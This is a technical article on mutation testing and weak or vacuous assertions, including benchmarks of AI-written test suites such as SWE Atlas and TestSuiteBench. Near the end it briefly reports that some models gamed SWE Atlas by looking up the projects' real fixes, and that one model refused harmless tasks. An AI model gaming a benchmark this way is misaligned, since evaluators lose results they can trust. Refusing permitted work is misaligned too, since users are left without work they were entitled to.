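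PIT almost never mutates some kinds of statement. Across the 27 projects, it mutated none of the 153 `continue` statements, four of the 588 `break` statements and 82 of the 1,997 `throw` statements. The 350 pseudo-tested statements in required methods included 16 `throw`, nine `break` and two `continue` statements, and PIT mutated none of these 27. A `throw` statement raises an error, so it often guards against bad input. One such statement, also in Commons Codec, should report malformed text, but its test passes even if no error is raised, the same mistake as in the Commons Collections test.

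Maton and colleagues examined 119 of the pseudo-tested statements by hand to find out why they were pseudo-tested. They set aside 27 that were logging code, equivalent mutants or mistakes by the tool. Of the other 92, 70 had no assertion aimed at them, nine had no test aimed at them, and seven had an assertion that checked only part of the result. The last six came from tests that expect an error. In one project, a test made several calls and expected the last one to raise a certain error. If an earlier call raised the same type of error by mistake, the test still passed.

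Maton and colleagues recommend trying statement deletion before full mutation testing. They cite an earlier study in which test suites that caught every deleted statement also killed 92% of a full set of mutants, while needing 81% fewer mutants. The saving over PIT is doubtful, however, because the 27 projects had about 50,000 executed statements to delete, while PIT made about 48,000 mutants in the methods that the tests executed. Maton and colleagues had not yet measured how long their approach takes. On this evidence, its advantage is that it reaches statements PIT does not mutate.

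### cargo-mutants for Rust

The Rust tool cargo-mutants applies the same idea outside Java, combining whole-body replacement with small edits in one run. It chooses replacement values based on a function's return type and builds them from simpler ones. For a function that returns either a true-or-false value or an error, it tries "success, true" and "success, false". For a list, it tries an empty list and lists with one element. It also swaps operators, such as + for −, and deletes minus signs and negations.

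Rust has no null, so most replacements are ordinary values of the right type, which probably cause fewer crashes than the nulls that Descartes returns.

A mutant is caught if a test fails, missed if all tests pass, unviable if it doesn't compile, and timed out if the tests run too long. The user guide shows a run on a small file-copying library that tested 14 mutants in eight seconds, with nine caught, two missed and three unviable. One of the missed mutants replaced the function that copies symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, with code that did nothing and reported success. A test reached the function but did not adequately check its work.

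Users can also supply an error value for the tool to return. If no test fails when a function always returns an error, its tests may cover only the cases in which it should fail. Users can mark a function to be skipped, which leaves the decision visible in the code. The guide suggests this for functions that affect speed but not results, such as those that manage a cache. It also recommends running the tool in a container if the program writes or deletes files, because a mutant might delete the wrong ones.

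The tool is in active use in 2026. Debian's *News for package rust-cargo-mutants* records that version 27.0.0 arrived in March, and the cargo-mutants package page lists version 27.1.0. Its maintainer described it in August 2025 as an actively maintained spare-time project. When code sets some fields of a record and takes default values for the rest, newer versions can delete one of the set fields, which shows whether any test depends on it. Thoughtworks' *cargo mutants* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's guide to new technology, rated the tool "Trial" in April.

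### Equivalent mutants

A surviving mutant does not always mean that a test is missing, because it may be equivalent to the original, as in this Python example:

```python
def all_recognised(unknown):
    return len(unknown) == 0    # mutant: len(unknown) <= 0
```

Changing a check that a list's length is "equal to 0" to "at most 0" normally has no effect, because a length is never negative. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025) report this change in a real project in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*. They point out that a test could still kill the mutant by replacing Python's built-in `len` function with one that returns negative numbers. Whether a mutant is equivalent therefore depends on what a test may reasonably do.

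No program can recognise every equivalent mutant. Suppose one could, and take any program `p` that either finishes normally or runs forever:

```python
def original():
    p()
    return 1

def mutant():
    p()
    return 2
```

If `p` runs forever, neither function returns and the two are equivalent. If `p` finishes, they return different numbers. A program that could always recognise equivalence could therefore determine whether any `p` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every `p`. The proof rules out a perfect detector, but not one that is right about most of the mutants that arise in practice.

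*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary from 4% to 39%. This range makes a raw mutation score hard to interpret. A test suite that kills 600 of 1,000 mutants has killed 62.5% of those it could kill if 40 are equivalent, but 98% if 390 are. Extreme mutation has less of this problem because the tool can exclude most equivalent cases in advance.

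Testers have to judge whether a mutant is equivalent by using the specification, not the verdict of the tests they are measuring. *Bounded Loops* shows that if testers treat every mutant the tests accept as equivalent and discard it, only mutants that the tests reject remain, so even a vacuous test suite appears to miss nothing.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

Shu and colleagues tested language models on 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs of C functions. Each pair contained an original and a mutant labelled as equivalent or non-equivalent. They scored each detector by F1, which ranges from 0% to 100% and combines the share of the detector's verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They averaged F1 over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants.

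| Detector | F1, Java | F1, C |
|---|---|---|
| Best compiler-based method | 51% | 10% |
| GPT-4 (2023), asked directly | 54% | 19% |
| UniXCoder, further trained on the task | 87% | 88% |
| CodeT5+, further trained on the task | 86% | 92% |

The compiler-based method compiles both versions and compares the results. Shu and colleagues counted every pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer, which lowers its scores. GPT-4's result is poor. A detector that always gave the more common answer would score about 46% on the Java pairs and 45% on the C pairs.

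The small models did much better after training on half of the pairs, but they were tested on the other half, which came from the same 19 Java and 18 C programs. The results may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar code. The general-purpose models in the study are several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

A model's mistakes matter most when it calls a killable mutant equivalent, because that hides a gap in the tests. To measure how often this happens, Straubinger and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to either write a test for each of 7,380 mutants from ten Python projects or declare the mutant equivalent. It declared 2,427 mutants equivalent in at least one of several set-ups, but model-written tests killed 1,685 of these. The researchers checked 122 of the remaining 742 by hand and found simple tests that killed 98. They estimate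 that only about 146 of the 2,427, or 6%, were equivalent.

*SWE-ABS* (2026), a more recent project that strengthens the tests of a coding benchmark, had a far better result. It used a language model to judge whether mutants were equivalent, and the model agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 randomly chosen mutants. But if only a few of the 100 were equivalent, a judge that never declared equivalence would also agree with the labels almost every time. It is therefore safest to use the model's verdicts to order the surviving mutants for review. A test that kills a mutant proves that a verdict of "equivalent" was wrong, and asking for such a test usually takes little effort.

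### A cost estimate

The running time of a mutation test is roughly

time = n × k × (b + s × t)

where n is the number of methods, k the number of mutants per method, b the time to build each mutant, t the time for the whole test suite and s the share of the suite that runs on each mutant.

Betka and Wagner's project had 2,041 methods and 2,706 extreme mutants, or 1.33 per method. PIT changes the compiled code directly, so b is close to zero. The value of t is 12 seconds. Running the whole suite on every mutant would take nine hours, but PIT ran an average of only 221 of the 11,424 tests on each, about 2%, which lowers the estimate to 10 minutes. The measured time was 13 minutes. For PIT's default edits, the same calculation gives 74 minutes against a measured 37, so the formula is accurate to within a factor of about two.

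Most teams do not need to test everything after each change. Suppose a change touches 20 methods, with the same number of mutants per method and the same share of pseudo-tested methods (14%) as in the whole project:

| | All 2,041 methods | 20 changed methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 2,706 | 27 |
| Whole suite on each mutant | 9 h | 5 min |
| Whole suite plus a 5-second build | 13 h | 8 min |
| 2% of the suite on each mutant | 10 min | 6 s |
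| Pseudo-tested methods to review | 291 | 3 |
| Review at five minutes each | 24 h | 15 min |

The tests first run once on the unchanged program, which adds 12 seconds. The row with a build is closer to what happens in Rust, where cargo-mutants rebuilds the program for each mutant. Splitting the 13 hours among eight machines would reduce the wait to just over an hour and a half but would not reduce the total work. Restricting the run to changed code reduces both the wait and the total work, and shortens the review from three working days to a quarter of an hour.

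The cargo-mutants option for changed code mutates only the parts of the program that changed and ignores changes to the tests. If somebody deletes an assertion and touches nothing else, the tool creates no mutants and reports no problem. A change in one file can also leave code in another file less well tested. The guide therefore advises against relying on these short runs alone. In a project like Betka and Wagner's, a full nightly run with Descartes would cover both cases and take 13 minutes of machine time.

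## Finding weak assertions by reading the tests

Mutation testing requires that the program builds and its tests run. A linter searches source code for suspicious patterns without building or running it, so it can check a test while somebody is still writing it. It reliably finds tests without assertions and some assertions that are always true. However, it cannot determine whether a sensible-looking assertion would fail if the code broke.

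### How a linter reads a test

A linter first parses the test, which turns the text into a syntax tree. Each node of the tree is one construct in the code, with its parts below it. For example, many tests check a program's exit code, the number it returns when it finishes, where 0 normally means success. Python parses `assert result.returncode == 0` into roughly this tree:

```
Assert
└── Compare (==)
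    ├── Attribute "returncode"
    │   └── Name "result"
    └── Constant 0
```

A lint rule describes a shape to look for in the tree. This small linter has two rules:

```python
import ast

def compares_exit_code(assertion):
    check = assertion.test
    return (isinstance(check, ast.Compare)
            and isinstance(check.left, ast.Attribute)
            and check.left.attr == "returncode")

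def lint(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef) and node.name.startswith("test_"):
            found = [n for n in ast.walk(node) if isinstance(n, ast.Assert)]
            if not found:
                print(node.name, "has no assertions")
            elif all(compares_exit_code(a) for a in found):
                print(node.name, "checks only exit codes")
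```

The linter finds every function in the file whose name starts with `test_` and collects the assertions inside it. It has to consider a test's assertions together, because checking the exit code is harmless if another assertion checks the output.

Python tests can make assertions by calling a method such as `self.assertEqual`, which the parser treats as an ordinary function call. The linter would wrongly report that such a test has no assertions.

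### Six kinds of weak assertion

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses a linter with 21 rules to flag weak tests written by an AI agent, and the agent then revises them. The tests are for a benchmark that asks other AI agents to recreate a program from its documentation and a copy that they can run but not read.

Suppose the discount function is now a command-line program. Given the price 200, it prints 180.0 and returns exit code 0. Each of these tests has a weakness that the linter looks for:

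```python
def test_exit_code():
    result = run("discount 200")
    assert result.returncode == 0

def test_either_or():
    result = run("discount 200")
    assert result.stdout == "180.0\n" or result.stdout == "200.0\n"

def test_short_substring():
    result = run("discount 200")
    assert "0" in result.stdout

def test_swallowed_exception():
    result = run("discount 200")
    try:
        assert float(result.stdout) == 180
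    except Exception:
        pass

def test_tautology():
    result = run("discount 200")
    assert len(result.stdout) >= 0

def test_branch():
    result = run("discount 200")
    if result.stdout:
        assert result.stdout == "180.0\n"
```

A failed assertion in Python raises an exception, which `test_swallowed_exception` catches, so the test passes anyway. The assertion in `test_tautology` always holds because a length is never negative. The assertion in `test_branch` runs only if the program prints something.

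The table shows the test results for three broken programs. "Silent" prints nothing and returns 0, "No discount" prints 200.0 and returns 0, and "Crash" prints nothing and returns 1.

| Test | Silent | No discount | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code only | passes | passes | fails |
| Either-or | fails | passes | fails |
| Short substring | fails | passes | fails |
| Swallowed exception | passes | passes | passes |
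| Tautology | passes | passes | passes |
| Assertion in a branch | passes | fails | passes |

Other rules cover tests that compare the output with a stored file of expected results. If the test writes that file, it may be comparing the program with itself, like the Commons IO test that compared two outputs of the same class. Another rule flags assertions inside a loop when nothing checks that the loop has any items.

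Yang and colleagues also ran the tests on a dummy program in place of the real one. Feedback from the linter and from runs on both programs reduced the average share of a task's tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. They discarded any tests that the dummy still passed afterward. Four AI models' pass rates were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Because the agent received all the feedback together, these figures do not show how much the linter contributed.

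### Combining lint rules with a dummy program

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramGym*, use a similar approach to build training environments for agents that recreate programs. Weak tests would be costly here, because the tests supply the feedback for training. A test t enters the final suite only if it meets four conditions:

- t passes on the reference program.
- t gives the same result when run again on the reference program.
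- t fails on a dummy program that produces no meaningful output.
- A linter with 37 rules finds no error in t.

The dummy run applies extreme mutation to a whole program. It measures each test's strength on a single alternative, and every test must have a strength of 1.

*ProgramGym* also needs the linter because even a weak test can reject a dummy program that prints nothing. A test that looks for the word "success" fails on the dummy but passes on any wrong program that prints "success". One of the lint rules rejects assertions that rely on such generic words.

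Running the tests against the dummy catches some weak assertions that the linter misses. Suppose the discount program has a quiet mode that should print nothing, and a test asserts that the output equals the empty string. This is an exact comparison, so none of the rules on assertion strength flag it. But a dummy that prints nothing also passes the test, so passing does not show that the program did any work.

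The two checks at first gave very different results on one part of violet, a program that Yang and colleagues use as an example. None of its tests passed the linter, although the dummy passed only 1.41% of them. By the fourth round of revisions, 98.3% of the tests passed the linter and the dummy passed none. The final suites for all 1,648 programs contain 665,512 tests.

Some weak tests can still get through because the linter treats either-or assertions and short substrings as warnings, not errors. Tests like `test_either_or` and `test_short_substring` could therefore meet all four conditions. The agent sees the warnings and may strengthen the tests, but the final filter does not require it to.

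### Rotten green tests

A lint rule can warn that an assertion might not run, but only running the test shows whether it does. In *Rotten Green Tests*, Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019) call a passing ("green") test rotten if it contains an assertion that never executes. They ran their tool on 19,905 tests from mature projects in the Pharo programming language and identified 294 (1.5%) as rotten. Some of these had been in the projects for at least five years.

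Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, built a similar tool for Java. It reads each test to find its assertions, including those in helper methods, and then runs the test and records which lines execute. This is the familiar coverage measurement applied to the test instead of the program. In 67 popular projects, the tool reported 427 tests in 26 projects:

| Kind | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
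| Assertion in a branch that the test does not take | 253 | A Flink test checks a type's details only if they are available, and they never are |
| Other assertion that does not run | 110 | A Sentinel test has an assertion inside a loop over a list that is always empty |
| Early return before the assertions | 48 | A Flink test stops if a feature is unsupported, and it always is |
| Assertion written to fail | 16 | A ReflectASM test uses `assertTrue(false)` instead of the standard `fail()` |

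The last group is a matter of style, and the tool does not check whether those assertions run. In the other groups, an unexecuted assertion is not always a mistake. A test in StreamEx has one assertion for Java 9 and another for other versions, so only one can run at a time. The tool labels such cases separately.

These tools also miss tests whose assertions stop running only when the code breaks. In the Amazon test described earlier, the assertion runs as long as `prepareSocket` works. The assertion in the Commons Math test that loops over a sorted array also runs as long as the tested method works. Neither test is rotten, and the problem appears only when the body of the tested method is emptied.

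### What AI agents assert

Researchers can also use syntax trees to classify assertions in thousands of AI-written tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs in which agents using six language models tried to resolve 500 reported issues in Python projects. They analysed the contents of 8,041 test files from five of the models. The sixth, GPT-5.2, wrote test files for only 12 of the 500 issues.

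They sorted 8,796 assertions into four categories:

| Category | What the assertion checks | Example | Share, by model | Share, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity | truth, identity, existence or type | `price is not None` | 15–20% | 18% |
| Property | a property, without fixing the exact result | `"total" in receipt` | 17–23% | 20% |
| Relational | a range, an approximate value or an expected exception | `0 <= price <= 200` | 4–9% | 5% |
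| Exact | equality with an expected value or structure | `price == 180` | 52–60% | 57% |

An assertion that combines several checks goes into the category furthest down the table. An either-or assertion that accepts two exact values therefore counts as exact, although the *ProgramBench* linter would flag it. This hardly affects the results, because only 1.8% of the assertions combine checks.

The files also contained 44,196 statements that print a value computed by the program, about five for every assertion. A print statement does not compare the value with anything, so a test that only prints, just like the call-only test of the discount function, passes unless the program crashes. During a run, the agent can act as the oracle by reading the output and judging it. If the file stays in the project afterwards, nothing in it checks the printed values.

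More testing did not clearly help the agents. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write new test files, it resolved 359 issues, the same number as before, and Gemini 3 Pro resolved 5 fewer. When told not to write any, Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 13 fewer and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner resolved 9 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the losses for the models that wrote fewer tests could still be real. Chen and colleagues did not examine whether stronger assertions would have helped.

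*Beyond Test Presence*, published in July 2026, compared tests written by AI agents with tests written by people. Its analyser looks up the name of every function call inside a test in lists of weak and strong assertions. It treats `assertTrue(x)` as weak if x is a plain variable, but as strong if x is a comparison or another function call. The weak share of 14.63% mentioned earlier comes from a random sample of 24,941 agent-written files. The share was 11.92% in 24,941 human-written files.

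Even this small gap is unreliable. The analyser recognises function calls, but many Python tests use the plain `assert` statement, which is not a call, so it misses them. The small linter above has the opposite blind spot. The analyser found assertions in only 1,730 of the human-written files and 4,046 of the agent-written ones, and the paper acknowledges that this problem prevents a direct comparison.

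The agents also used more assertion names that the analyser did not recognise (11.58%, against 1.46% for people). Some of these may be a project's own helper methods, and others may be misspelled or invented. A Python test normally fails when it calls a method that does not exist, so misspelled or invented names are easier to notice than vacuous assertions.

The weak shares in the two studies are both around 15%, but they are not comparable because the studies classify checks differently. *Beyond Test Presence* counts a check that a list contains an item as weak, while Chen and colleagues count it as a property check. *Beyond Test Presence* also counts a check for an expected exception as strong, while Chen and colleagues put it in the relational category.

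### Where the form of an assertion misleads

An exact comparison can be nearly useless if the input is badly chosen. Of the four mutants of the original discount function, the assertion `discounted(0) == 0` kills only Empty, which returns null. It misses Surcharge, No discount and Boundary because they all return 0 for this input, so its strength is 1/4, the same as the not-null test's. It would also miss Empty if that mutant returned 0 instead of null. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes an AI-written test with this flaw.

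Conversely, a type check can be the right check. Suppose the shop requires prices in Python's `Decimal` type because floating-point numbers cannot represent amounts such as 0.1 exactly. Python treats `Decimal(180)` and `180.0` as equal, so an assertion that the price equals 180 accepts both. A type check rejects the floating-point value.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) provides some evidence from three projects, where it ran AI-written tests on the original program and on versions with a deliberate fault. The few tests that passed on the original and failed on the faulty version mostly checked exact values, types or shapes, and only 3–9% expected an exception. Among tests that failed on the original and passed on the faulty version, and so enforced the fault, 37–57% expected an exception. *Beyond Test Presence* would classify those expected exceptions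 as strong, but a strict assertion can still require the wrong behaviour.

Checking only exit codes can also be enough. An example test in *ProgramBench* compresses data with the program zstd, then uses zstd to verify the file, which should return 0. The test then changes one byte and verifies the file again, which should return a nonzero code. A program that always returns the same exit code fails this test, but the linter's rules classify tests that check only exit codes as weak. *ProgramGym* treats breaking the equivalent rule as an error, so its pipeline would exclude a test like this however well it performed on the dummy.

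A missing assertion is the hardest problem to find by reading tests. The earlier `VList` test checks the exact size of the list, which no lint rule would question, but it does not check the version number. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found that many gaps also need a different input or a test closer to the method, so even a perfect reviewer would miss them by reading the assertions without studying the code.

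### Language models and people as reviewers

A language model can read both the test and the code, so it could in principle notice a missing assertion. The available studies mostly give it the easier task of recognising "test smells", or signs of poor test design. *Evaluating LLM's Effectiveness in Detecting and Correcting Test Smells* (Santana, Santos Junior and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the definition of a smell and asked whether a particular test had it. For each of the 15 smells, half the sampled tests had it, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 74% in Python and 80% in Java. In an earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Detecting Test Smells* (2024), ChatGPT-4 did best, with 70%.

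These figures are weak evidence about vacuous tests. Santana and colleagues used the output of two rule-based linters as the correct answers, so they measured how often a model's answers matched a linter's. Many smells are also unrelated to vacuity. "Assertion roulette", for example, means that a test has several assertions without explanatory messages. The exact-value test of the discount function has this smell if its two assertions lack messages, but it kills three of the four mutants.

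In *Agentic LMs* (2025), a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, was given short definitions of test smells and found every instance of them. A model that reported a smell in every test would do the same, so this result means little without the rate of false alarms. The models in these studies are all old, and current ones may do much better. To check a model's verdict that a test is weak, one can ask it for a broken version of the code that the test would accept, then run the test on that version.

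Leith compared Claude-written and human-written tests across a large collection, and reading the tests against a qualitative rubric gave the same overall result as three methods that involved running them. But agreement on the overall result does not show that a reader can pick out the individual tests that would miss a fault.

There seems to be no controlled experiment on how often human reviewers notice vacuous tests, but indirect evidence shows that people overlook some. Rotten tests remained in Pharo for years, and the faulty tests that Vera-Pérez and colleagues repaired came from well-known libraries whose developers accepted the repairs once they saw them. These studies don't include the vacuous tests that reviewers catch before the code is merged.

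## How AI-written tests fare when the code is broken

Running a test on broken code shows whether it catches the fault, which someone reading the test can only guess. In 2026, researchers ran tests written by AI agents on code they had broken in different ways. Emptying the function under test exposes vacuous checks, and most tests from strong agents detected this change. Breaking one requirement at a time mainly exposes missing cases, and even the best agent's tests failed to catch almost half of these faults.

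### The no-op stub in SWE Atlas

*SWE Atlas*, which the data company Scale AI published in May 2026, contains 90 test-writing tasks from 11 software projects. In each task, an agent receives a project with some tests missing and a request in plain language to test a certain behaviour. It writes the tests and a list of their names, and the submission then goes through three checks:

1. A language model confirms that the list matches the tests.
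2. The mutation check runs the listed tests on the working code, where they must all pass, and then on a copy in which a no-op stub replaces the code under test. There they must all fail.
3. A language model compares the tests with a list of cases that experts consider essential.

The published score counts only submissions that pass all three. For the mutation check alone, *SWE Atlas* plots the pass rates of eight models on a chart whose axis runs from 45% to 80%, without printing exact values. Even the best model therefore failed the check on roughly a fifth of attempts or more. The combined scores with the same simple agent software were much lower, from 18.6% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, mostly because the tests left out essential cases.

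A submission can fail the mutation check without containing a vacuous test. One listed test that passes on the stub is enough to fail the submission, and that test may be sound but concern another part of the program. This rule also makes submissions with more tests more likely to fail. If each test independently had a 5% chance of passing on the stub, 23% of submissions with five tests would fail the check, and 64% of those with twenty. This may partly explain why models that wrote more tests failed the check more often.

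The check can also miss vacuous tests. Some stubs return a fixed value, but others throw a "not implemented" error, and any test that reaches them fails unless it catches the error. A test with no assertions that calls one of these stubs would therefore pass the check.

Scale's accounts of the failures differ. Siegel (2026), in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, calls weak assertions the biggest failure mode in test writing. The *SWE Atlas* leaderboard lists missing cases as the biggest, and attributes failures of the mutation check to tests unrelated to the requested behaviour. The paper reports weak assertions as a recurring pattern in the mutation failures of top models. None of the three gives counts, so the share of failures that come from vacuous assertions is unknown.

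### Three assertions that hold for an empty function

The paper's main example comes from paperless-ngx, a program for archiving documents that can also collect them from a mailbox. The function `handle_mail_rule` processes the messages in a mailbox according to a user's rule, and the stub replaces its body with `return 0`.

GPT-5.4 tested a mailbox in which somebody had already read both messages, so the function should leave them alone. The test asserted that the function returned 0, that a count of calls was still 0 and that the mailbox still held two messages. All three assertions are correct, and all three also hold if the function does nothing. The reference solution tests situations in which the function has to change something:

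| Situation | What the test checks | Working code | `return 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages already read (GPT-5.4) | returned number | 0 | 0 |
| | count of calls | 0 | 0 |
| | messages in the mailbox | 2 | 2 |
| Mark unread messages as read (reference) | count of calls | 2 | 0 |
| Delete messages (reference) | messages in the mailbox | 1 | 3 |

As in the earlier test that a price of 0 stays 0, the choice of input makes these exact comparisons vacuous for the stub.

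GPT-5.4's test is still useful against another fault. If somebody broke the function so that it processed every message, read or unread, the test should fail. Suppose a simplified version of the function returns the number of messages it processed. A single test can then cover both faults:

```python
def test_only_unread_messages():
    mailbox = [read("a"), unread("b"), unread("c")]
    assert handle_mail_rule(mailbox) == 2
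```

The stub returns 0 and a function that ignores the read marks returns 3, so both fail. The two unread messages act as a positive control, like the permitted file read in the *Doc2Harness* benchmark.

*SWE Atlas* also found that agents mostly test what a function should do, and seldom test what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. Its rules make the second kind of test awkward to write, because a separate test that nothing happens will normally pass on a stub that does nothing, and the whole submission then fails. To avoid this, an agent has to put the positive control (a check that the function acts when it should) in the same test.

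### Newer models on the same tasks

Scores have risen since May. These are combined scores from the leaderboard, each with a margin of error of five to six percentage points:

| Model | Agent software | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 53.7% |
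| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (best in May) | Codex | 44.4% |

The leaderboard does not list separate mutation results for these models, but the combined score sets a lower limit on the mutation pass rate. A submission counts as solved only if it passes the mutation check, so Fable 5.1 must have passed the check on at least 67% of its attempts.

Comparisons with May's results are only approximate because Scale changed the tasks in July, after it noticed that models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were looking up the projects' real fixes online or in installed packages. Scale also doubled the number of steps that newer models may take in mini-SWE-agent. Fable 5's score probably understates its skill, because its security filters made it refuse some harmless tasks and Scale counted each refusal as a failure.

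### TestSuiteBench

A test suite that fails when a function is empty may still miss a fault in one of the function's behaviors. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures this by having agents write complete test suites for 165 open-source command-line applications, mainly in Rust, Go, C and C++. The agents received only a plain-language specification, without the program or its code.

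The benchmark starts from the applications and reference tests in *ProgramBench*. A coding agent turned each reference suite (median 679 tests) into a specification (median about 5,600 words in 23 sections). Egashira and colleagues then had agents write trial programs and test suites from the specification, and corrected the specification wherever it had caused a failure. They repeated this until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures of the trial tests.

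They built the mutants in five steps:

1. For each section of the specification, an algorithm picks up to six reference tests that check its requirements. It prefers tests that belong to few other sections.
2. For each of these tests, an agent changes the program's source code to violate the requirement that the test checks.
3. A ranking keeps the three best mutants in each section. The best ones fail the intended test and as few others as possible.
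4. An agent revises mutants that still fail unrelated tests.
5. A final run removes any mutant that passes its intended test or fails more than 20% of the others.

The selection and revision raised the share of mutants killed by exactly one reference test from 32% to 73%. On average, a mutant fails only 0.17% of the tests not aimed at it. The resulting set has 12,130 mutants, about 74 per application.

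A narrow mutant might fail only on the exact input of one test, and other test suites can't be expected to contain that input. Egashira and colleagues therefore told the agent to change the program's logic. They compared the results for hostctl, a tool that manages lists of domain names. Without the instruction, the mutant failed only when a user added three domains with the same names as in the reference test. With the instruction, the mutant kept only the first of three domains, whatever their names.

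### What the three percentages mean together

Each agent also wrote its own version of the application from the same specification. Besides the mutation score, there are therefore two other measures:

validity = (agent's tests that pass on the reference program) / (all of the agent's tests)

reference pass rate = (reference tests that the agent's program passes) / (all reference tests)

The mutation score leaves out invalid tests because a test that fails on every program would otherwise kill every mutant. It also leaves out tests whose results vary between runs.

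| Model | Mutation score | Validity | Reference pass rate | Cost per test suite | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 | 4 |

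Opus 5's tests have a validity of 96.1%, so they rarely raise false alarms. Its reference pass rate of 91.8% means that it understood most of the requirements well enough to build a program that meets them. Yet in an average application with 74 mutants, its tests would catch about 41 and miss 33. If a new program passed all these tests, a person would still know little about whether it meets the requirements behind the 33 missed mutants.

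Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for most of the gap. When Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the working program to run, validity rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could now find the right answer for any input it tried, but it still didn't try many of the inputs that would have exposed the bugs.

The 55.5% score mostly measures how much of the specification a suite covers and, like any mutation score, does not translate into a share of real bugs caught. Egashira and colleagues chose mutants that are hard to catch by accident, and for most of them only one test in a suite of hundreds fails. If you deleted half of the reference tests at random, you would expect to lose about half of those mutants, even though every remaining test was as good as before.

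### Suite size, effort and cost

Larger suites did better in TestSuiteBench, but size alone was not enough. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. Opus 5 wrote only about 9% fewer, but its tests killed only about half of the mutants that the reference suites kill. Scores also tended to fall as specifications grew longer, and this tendency was stronger for Sol (correlation −0.42) than for Opus 5 (−0.16).

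*SWE Atlas* found the opposite relation between size and success, but on a different kind of task. It requires a few specific tests and penalises irrelevant ones, whereas a suite for a whole application has to cover hundreds of requirements.

More effort helped, with diminishing returns:

| Sol's reasoning setting | Cost per test suite | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.45 | 31.3% |
| Default | $0.89 | 37.7% |
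| Extra high | $2.40 | 46.5% |

Each doubling of the cost added about six percentage points. The agents had six hours for each application, but even Opus 5 used only 37 minutes on average.

Combining models helped less. Tests from Opus 5, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus 5 alone when every mutant counts equally. The three models' tests seem to miss many of the same cases.

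These scores may also overstate how well the agents would do in practice, because few real projects have such detailed specifications. For 30 applications that had extensive documentation of their own, Egashira and colleagues gave Sol that documentation instead of the researchers' specification. Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. It wrote 40% fewer tests, and a smaller share of them were valid.

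### Missing cases and empty checks

A mutant can survive because no test tries the relevant input, which makes the suite incomplete, or because a test tries it and accepts the wrong result. Egashira and colleagues describe four mutants that show the difference. Sol's tests missed all four and Opus 5's missed two:

| What the mutant does | Why Sol's tests miss it | Why Opus 5's tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
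| ast-grep, a code search tool, ignores the second of two files | they search only one file | (killed) |
| cmatrix, a screen animation, stops when all characters should be bold | they try only occasional bold characters | (killed) |
| ast-grep ignores JavaScript `await` expressions if the user names no file | they never search for `await` | they search for it only in Python |
| ast-grep writes a script for the wrong command shell | they never check a script for the requested shell | they check only that the script is long and mentions some commands |

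Five of the six misses happened because the tests lacked a case that would expose the bug. In the last one, Opus 5's test requested a script for the Elvish shell and received one for Zsh instead. The test still passed because both scripts are long and mention commands. Its assertion is vacuous for this mutant but only weak in general, since a program that printed nothing would fail it.

These four mutants are illustrations, so the proportion may not hold for the other 12,126. But Egashira and colleagues report that missing input combinations and edge cases are common.

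The weaknesses that the two benchmarks expose therefore need different repairs. A suite that misses the second file needs another test, though its existing tests may all be fine. GPT-5.4's mailbox test already runs the right function, but it needs an input for which doing nothing is wrong. A suite with no vacuous tests could still have a mutation score of 55% on single-requirement faults, and one that catches every no-op stub could still miss most edge cases.

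### Scores depend on the mutants

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, because researchers can make mutants as easy or as hard to detect as they like. In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of mutant difficulty. They asked seven models, mostly from 2025, to write tests for 500 reported bugs in Python projects, and ran the tests on three sets of mutants. The first set came from fixed rules, such as swapping an operator. A language model wrote the second after seeing a few examples, and an agent that could explore the project wrote the third.

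| Model | Fixed rules | Model with examples | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 70% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 | 74% | 62% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 56% | 35% | 26% |
| Average of all seven | 71% | – | 40% |

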